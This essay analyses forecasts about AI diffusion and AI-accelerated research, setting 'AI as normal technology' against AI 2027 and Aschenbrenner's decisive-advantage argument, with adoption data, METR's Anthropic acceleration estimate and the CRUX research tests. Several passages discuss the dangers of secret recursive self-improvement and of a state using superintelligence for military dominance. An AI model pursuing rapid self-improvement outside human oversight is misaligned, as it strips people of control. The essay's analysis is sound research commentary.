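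Even together, these two claims don't rule out a decisive advantage. Suppose AI takes until 2060 to spread through farms, schools and hospitals, and the country that spreads it best ends up richest. A state might still use a system confined to a few laboratories and military units to disarm its rival in 2030. Ruling this out requires showing that such an attack would also need wide diffusion, that rivals would catch up before the leader could act, or that no AI could be so capable. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity is evidence that military power needs wide diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but that argument is separate from their case for slow adoption and much more contested.

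The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario discussed below, argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if AI is only as important as electricity, nobody will win the race for it. He says electricity left the balance of power unchanged and every developed country has it today. This supports the view that being first brings no decisive advantage, but conflicts with Ding's view that countries with the same technology can gain very different amounts from it. RAND, a research organisation, avoids confusion by distinguishing five AI races, including those to develop AGI, gain military benefit and adopt AI across the economy. Ding's evidence is mainly about the race to adopt AI.

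### Access without rewiring

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander emphasizes that an office worker can reach a chatbot through a browser, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wire the building to use electricity. The project also produced AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Alexander cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions. He concludes that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious ones.

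Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a capability at once, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

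The two sets of figures for doctors probably differ because the surveys counted different things. The thinking models are a more informative example, because their use rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to apply them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as proof that building good products matters. It also shows that a single software update can remove an obstacle for a vast number of people, which no maker of electric motors could do.

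Alexander also doubts that hours of use measure importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. In the AI 2027 scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. If a handful of organisations decide the outcome, national adoption rates are the wrong thing to measure. As evidence that these organisations are adopting AI quickly, Alexander cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. Both figures measure only deployment, so they are open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The case for rapid adoption is stronger for laboratories, because they face little regulation and their staff are expert users.

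### AI as the missing engineer

AI could itself do some of the work that, in Ding's theory, requires a country to have skill infrastructure. Alexander thinks AI fits easily into existing jobs because people can consult it as they would an assistant, and he expects it to help refit factories. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. This weakens an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, that social media companies still need roughly a million lines of hand-written code around their recommendation models.

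Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements. Regulation and failures to coordinate also remain obstacles. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In law, competition can cancel out the gains, since a lawyer who drafts faster may face an opponent who does the same.

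A hypothetical example shows what each side gets right. Suppose hospitals in one country need two years of software work and three years of trials, approval and retraining to adopt a system. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, adoption still takes 3.2 years, down from five. In a second country with fewer engineers, the software work takes four years and the rest takes the same three. The same speedup cuts that country's total from seven years to 3.4, so the gap between the countries shrinks from two years to about ten weeks.

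Adoption is still slow in this example, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but engineering skill hardly explains why one country is ahead. The objection is therefore more serious for Ding than for them. Diffusion might still decide which state gains, but the speed of approvals and reorganisation would matter more than the supply of engineers.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

Forecasts from history depend on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, while AI does some of the thinking, so electricity may be a poor guide. The critique cites chess as a warning. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, long maintained that a person working with a computer could beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added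 nothing to the partnership.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated the comparison. They argue that chess rewards speed of calculation, whereas chance limits performance in tasks such as predicting elections, and skilled people are already close to that limit. The critique's counterexample is predicting protein structures, where neither speed nor chance was the obstacle. Human accuracy stalled at around 40 percent, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

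This shows that AI can far exceed people at some valuable tasks, but not that hospitals will reorganise any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the established pattern of diffusion applies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. That is a modest starting point, given how few general-purpose technologies there are to learn from. The assumption is most persuasive where the delay comes from the adopters, because courts and hospitals are slow whatever they adopt. Even the critique grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The comparison with electricity is a much weaker guide to an AI laboratory that automates its own research, because that has no counterpart in electricity's history.

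### Limits outside the AI system

Alexander considers recursive self-improvement the main disagreement, and the AI Futures Project expected it to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in the essay, but in the guide they explain that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the AI system. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes models that improve quickly from an entire economy that improves itself, which would still face deployment bottlenecks.

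Yet how much an outside limit slows AI can depend on the AI itself. Alexander observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed partly reflect how much data the software required. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so inside real organisations. Cotra asked whether skills learned where data is plentiful might carry over to where it is scarce. If they do, AI will need less real-world practice, and one of the essay's speed limits will weaken.

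Other limits would barely change. A trial that checks whether patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, and a legislature still has to vote. Alexander suggests that superintelligence could influence officials to cut red tape, but this assumes the capability that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Their reply defends slow economic change well but is weaker against Aschenbrenner's military argument. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

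### What could prove the thesis wrong

Some readers became more sympathetic to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor said these readers had misunderstood it. The thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. Their follow-up essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers.

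This is consistent, because a theory about adoption should be judged by adoption. But it makes most AI news irrelevant to the thesis. The guide also concedes that many readers find the central claim, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, "almost tautological". Aschenbrenner could agree with that claim, since a state would have to deploy superintelligence to win a war with it.

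The prediction that AI's effects will take decades is much easier to test. Working hours, productivity and the reorganisation of firms would provide evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how fast change would have to be to refute it. The AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get a timeline from them and guessed 50 to 100 years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already share the AI 2027 worldview.

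On narrower points, the essay predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Neither test measures how quickly AI changes the economy, although a working assistant would suggest that products need less tailoring to each task than he thought.

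### Agreement with the AI 2027 team

The clearest test came in November 2025 with *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with members of the AI 2027 team. It followed a July workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such AI could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

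Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. Automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, and industries will hand over tasks gradually. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can develop only through long experience in the real world. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

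The near-term forecasts overlapped more than the public argument had suggested. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They disagreed about how much benchmark scores reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while AI 2027 treated some benchmarks as important evidence that AI would soon automate AI research.

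On policy, the two teams agree that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need the expertise to follow what the laboratories are doing. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, though only the AI 2027 team thinks it likely. They want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, safety incidents and test results. Laboratories would then find it harder to hide a large lead, but would not have to reveal the algorithms that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

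## 2026: what adoption data and faster AI research show

### Many users, little use

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor used an August 2024 survey to show how little people used AI at work. The US Census Bureau has since built up a longer record of use by firms, surveying 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 only 3.7 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share reached about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent, mainly because the question had changed. On the broader question, use rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to a consultancy's chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

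AI has reached a quarter of firms in about three years, much faster than electric motors spread through American factories. But the figures for motors measure how much of the factories' work was powered by electricity, whereas the Census Bureau counts a firm that used a chatbot once in two weeks the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

Large firms also use AI more than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, against 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. The share of firms using AI is therefore lower than the share of people who work at such firms, but it can be much higher than the share of working time that involves AI. For example, an economy might have 90 shops with 5 employees each and 10 companies with 500 each. If only the companies use AI,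 and each of their employees uses it for an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, then 10 percent of firms use AI, those firms employ 92 percent of workers, and 3.4 percent of working time involves AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

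AI may still have raised productivity slightly. If it still makes an hour of work done with it about a quarter more productive, as the 2024 survey implied, and staff use it as much as their executives do, output per worker rises by just under 1 percent, which few executives would notice. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. The Census Bureau also found little effect on jobs. In its survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees, compared with 94.6 percent two years earlier.

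These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of economic change. Firms are trying AI quickly, but few have reached the last of the four stages, in which organisations change to suit the technology. The productivity and employment answers date from early 2026, so they don't reflect the effects of the agents released since. The results also don't test Ding's comparison between countries or Aschenbrenner's military argument.

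### Revenue and the forecasts it beat

Revenue reflects depth of use better than user counts do, because heavy users pay more. In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) attributes much of the faster growth to the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

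A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. If one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $5 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

Growth still exceeded nearly all forecasts. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scores 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better than superforecasters but were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

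That sum is less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output, so it is compatible with slow change across the economy. But it is evidence against any version of the normal technology view in which businesses take many years to find many uses of AI worth paying for. It also fits leading-sector theory a little, because two American companies collect the money. But that theory depends on monopoly profits, and Todd thinks competition from open-source models probably keeps prices below the value customers receive.

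### Faster research at Anthropic

Aschenbrenner's argument depends far more on adoption inside AI laboratories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff studied computing power, staffing and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

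The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers.

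Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

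Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If computing power is fixed, algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, her very rough figure is ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

Cotra argues that better AI would speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also implies that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's help must keep growing just to keep progress at twice the old pace. One year at that pace therefore doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound or level off. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as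 Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI plausibly explains the difference. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

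Cotra thinks the observed pace already meets the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, although it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's estimate is better evidence that research has already sped up than Anthropic's announcement, which is a forecast, though from a company with unusually good information.

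The finding weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that a large increase in AI-assisted research might add little to progress. It supports the first part of Aschenbrenner's argument, but a doubling is far less than his tenfold acceleration. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead equals one year of progress at the old pace, compared with five years under a tenfold acceleration. METR's work has no bearing on whether any lead could overcome nuclear deterrence.

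### Checkable tasks and open-ended research

METR also tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

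The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimates in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true value behind an estimate of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

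Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies also looks harder for models than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those from Google's.

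Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research judgement directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of a project called CRUX in which Narayanan also took part. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

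The human experts gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without human engineering help. They also proposed hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but discarded the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

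Twelve collaborators had predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. Most of those who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have since appeared. They also acknowledge they don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures.

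That unknown determines whether the CRUX result conflicts with METR's. If researchers spent a fifth of their time on judgement that AI can't speed up, they would become at most five times as productive, even if AI did everything else instantly. Cotra's rough figure of ten requires that share to be a tenth or less. A fivefold increase would still fall within the range of four to nine that she thinks is enough to start doubling the pace of progress. AI could therefore double the speed of research while failing at judgement, but judgement would limit further acceleration unless AI got better at it.

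In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. A researcher who hands over most of the coding may still have to wait for experiments or discard the results. This objection applies more to figures for how much code AI writes and to researchers' reports of their own speed than to METR's main estimate, which measures how quickly the models improve.

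### What Narayanan and Kapoor now argue

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people by whether they take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks to its effects seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing institutions take only the bottlenecks seriously. The three place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

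Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly as an early warning. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to affect society only as fast as people and organisations change.

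They also treat bottlenecks more as problems to solve, and ask, for example, whether simulated testing and reformed regulators could shorten clinical trials. This is more useful to a government than a prediction of delay, but the length of the delay becomes harder to predict because it will depend partly on policy. This approach fits Ding's theory, since a country that reforms its institutions sooner should gain more from the same AI.

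### Scoring the forecasts

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up better than his forecasts about politics and competition.

| Type | Forecast in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, in his slower version | About 2 times at Anthropic, or 1.4 with other laboratories' models included |
| Technical | AI can do an AI researcher's whole job by about 2027 | Undecided; agents can do the engineering but failed the CRUX test |
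| Commercial | One large technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic reached it together by July |
| Competitive | Open models fall further behind the leading laboratories | Wrong so far; the best, which are Chinese, are some months behind |
| Political | The American government runs an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Undecided; private companies still build the leading models |
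| Political | China makes an all-out effort to build superintelligence | Little public sign of one |

He forecast technical progress by extending trends in computing power and algorithms, which continued, but governments' reactions follow no such trend. His error about competition matters more for his conclusion than the revenue figure, because a lead of a few months gives a state little time to use an advantage unless research becomes far faster than it is now. These results do not test the last steps of his argument, from superintelligence to military dominance.

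Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

Cotra's record is more mixed. In January 2026, her median forecast for the year-end time horizon was 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered this much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although the set of tasks had changed by then.

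### American and Chinese strategy

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. His claim is close to Aschenbrenner's view if winning means gaining a decisive advantage by reaching superintelligence first. As a claim about economic growth, it conflicts with Ding's historical cases.

China has put more emphasis on deployment. In August 2025 its State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan, which sets penetration targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The aim fits Ding's diffusion theory, though he doubts that China has the skill infrastructure to achieve it. Like the American adoption figures, the targets don't measure how deeply AI is used, so officials could meet them with widespread but shallow use.

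The economist Jason Furman doesn't think the AI race has a finish line. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he compares the leading laboratories to carmakers raising a top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers would care, but most people could manage with a much slower car. He also expects China and the United States to keep learning from and copying each other. A lead in AI may be harder to turn into a lasting monopoly than Facebook's lead was, because people joined Facebook to be where their friends were, while users can switch between ChatGPT and Claude fairly easily.

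Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". A government could have good reason to seek a lead in frontier AI for its security agencies while relying on diffusion for economic growth. Neither the Census Bureau nor Yotzov and colleagues surveyed Chinese firms, so their figures can't show which country is ahead in adopting AI.
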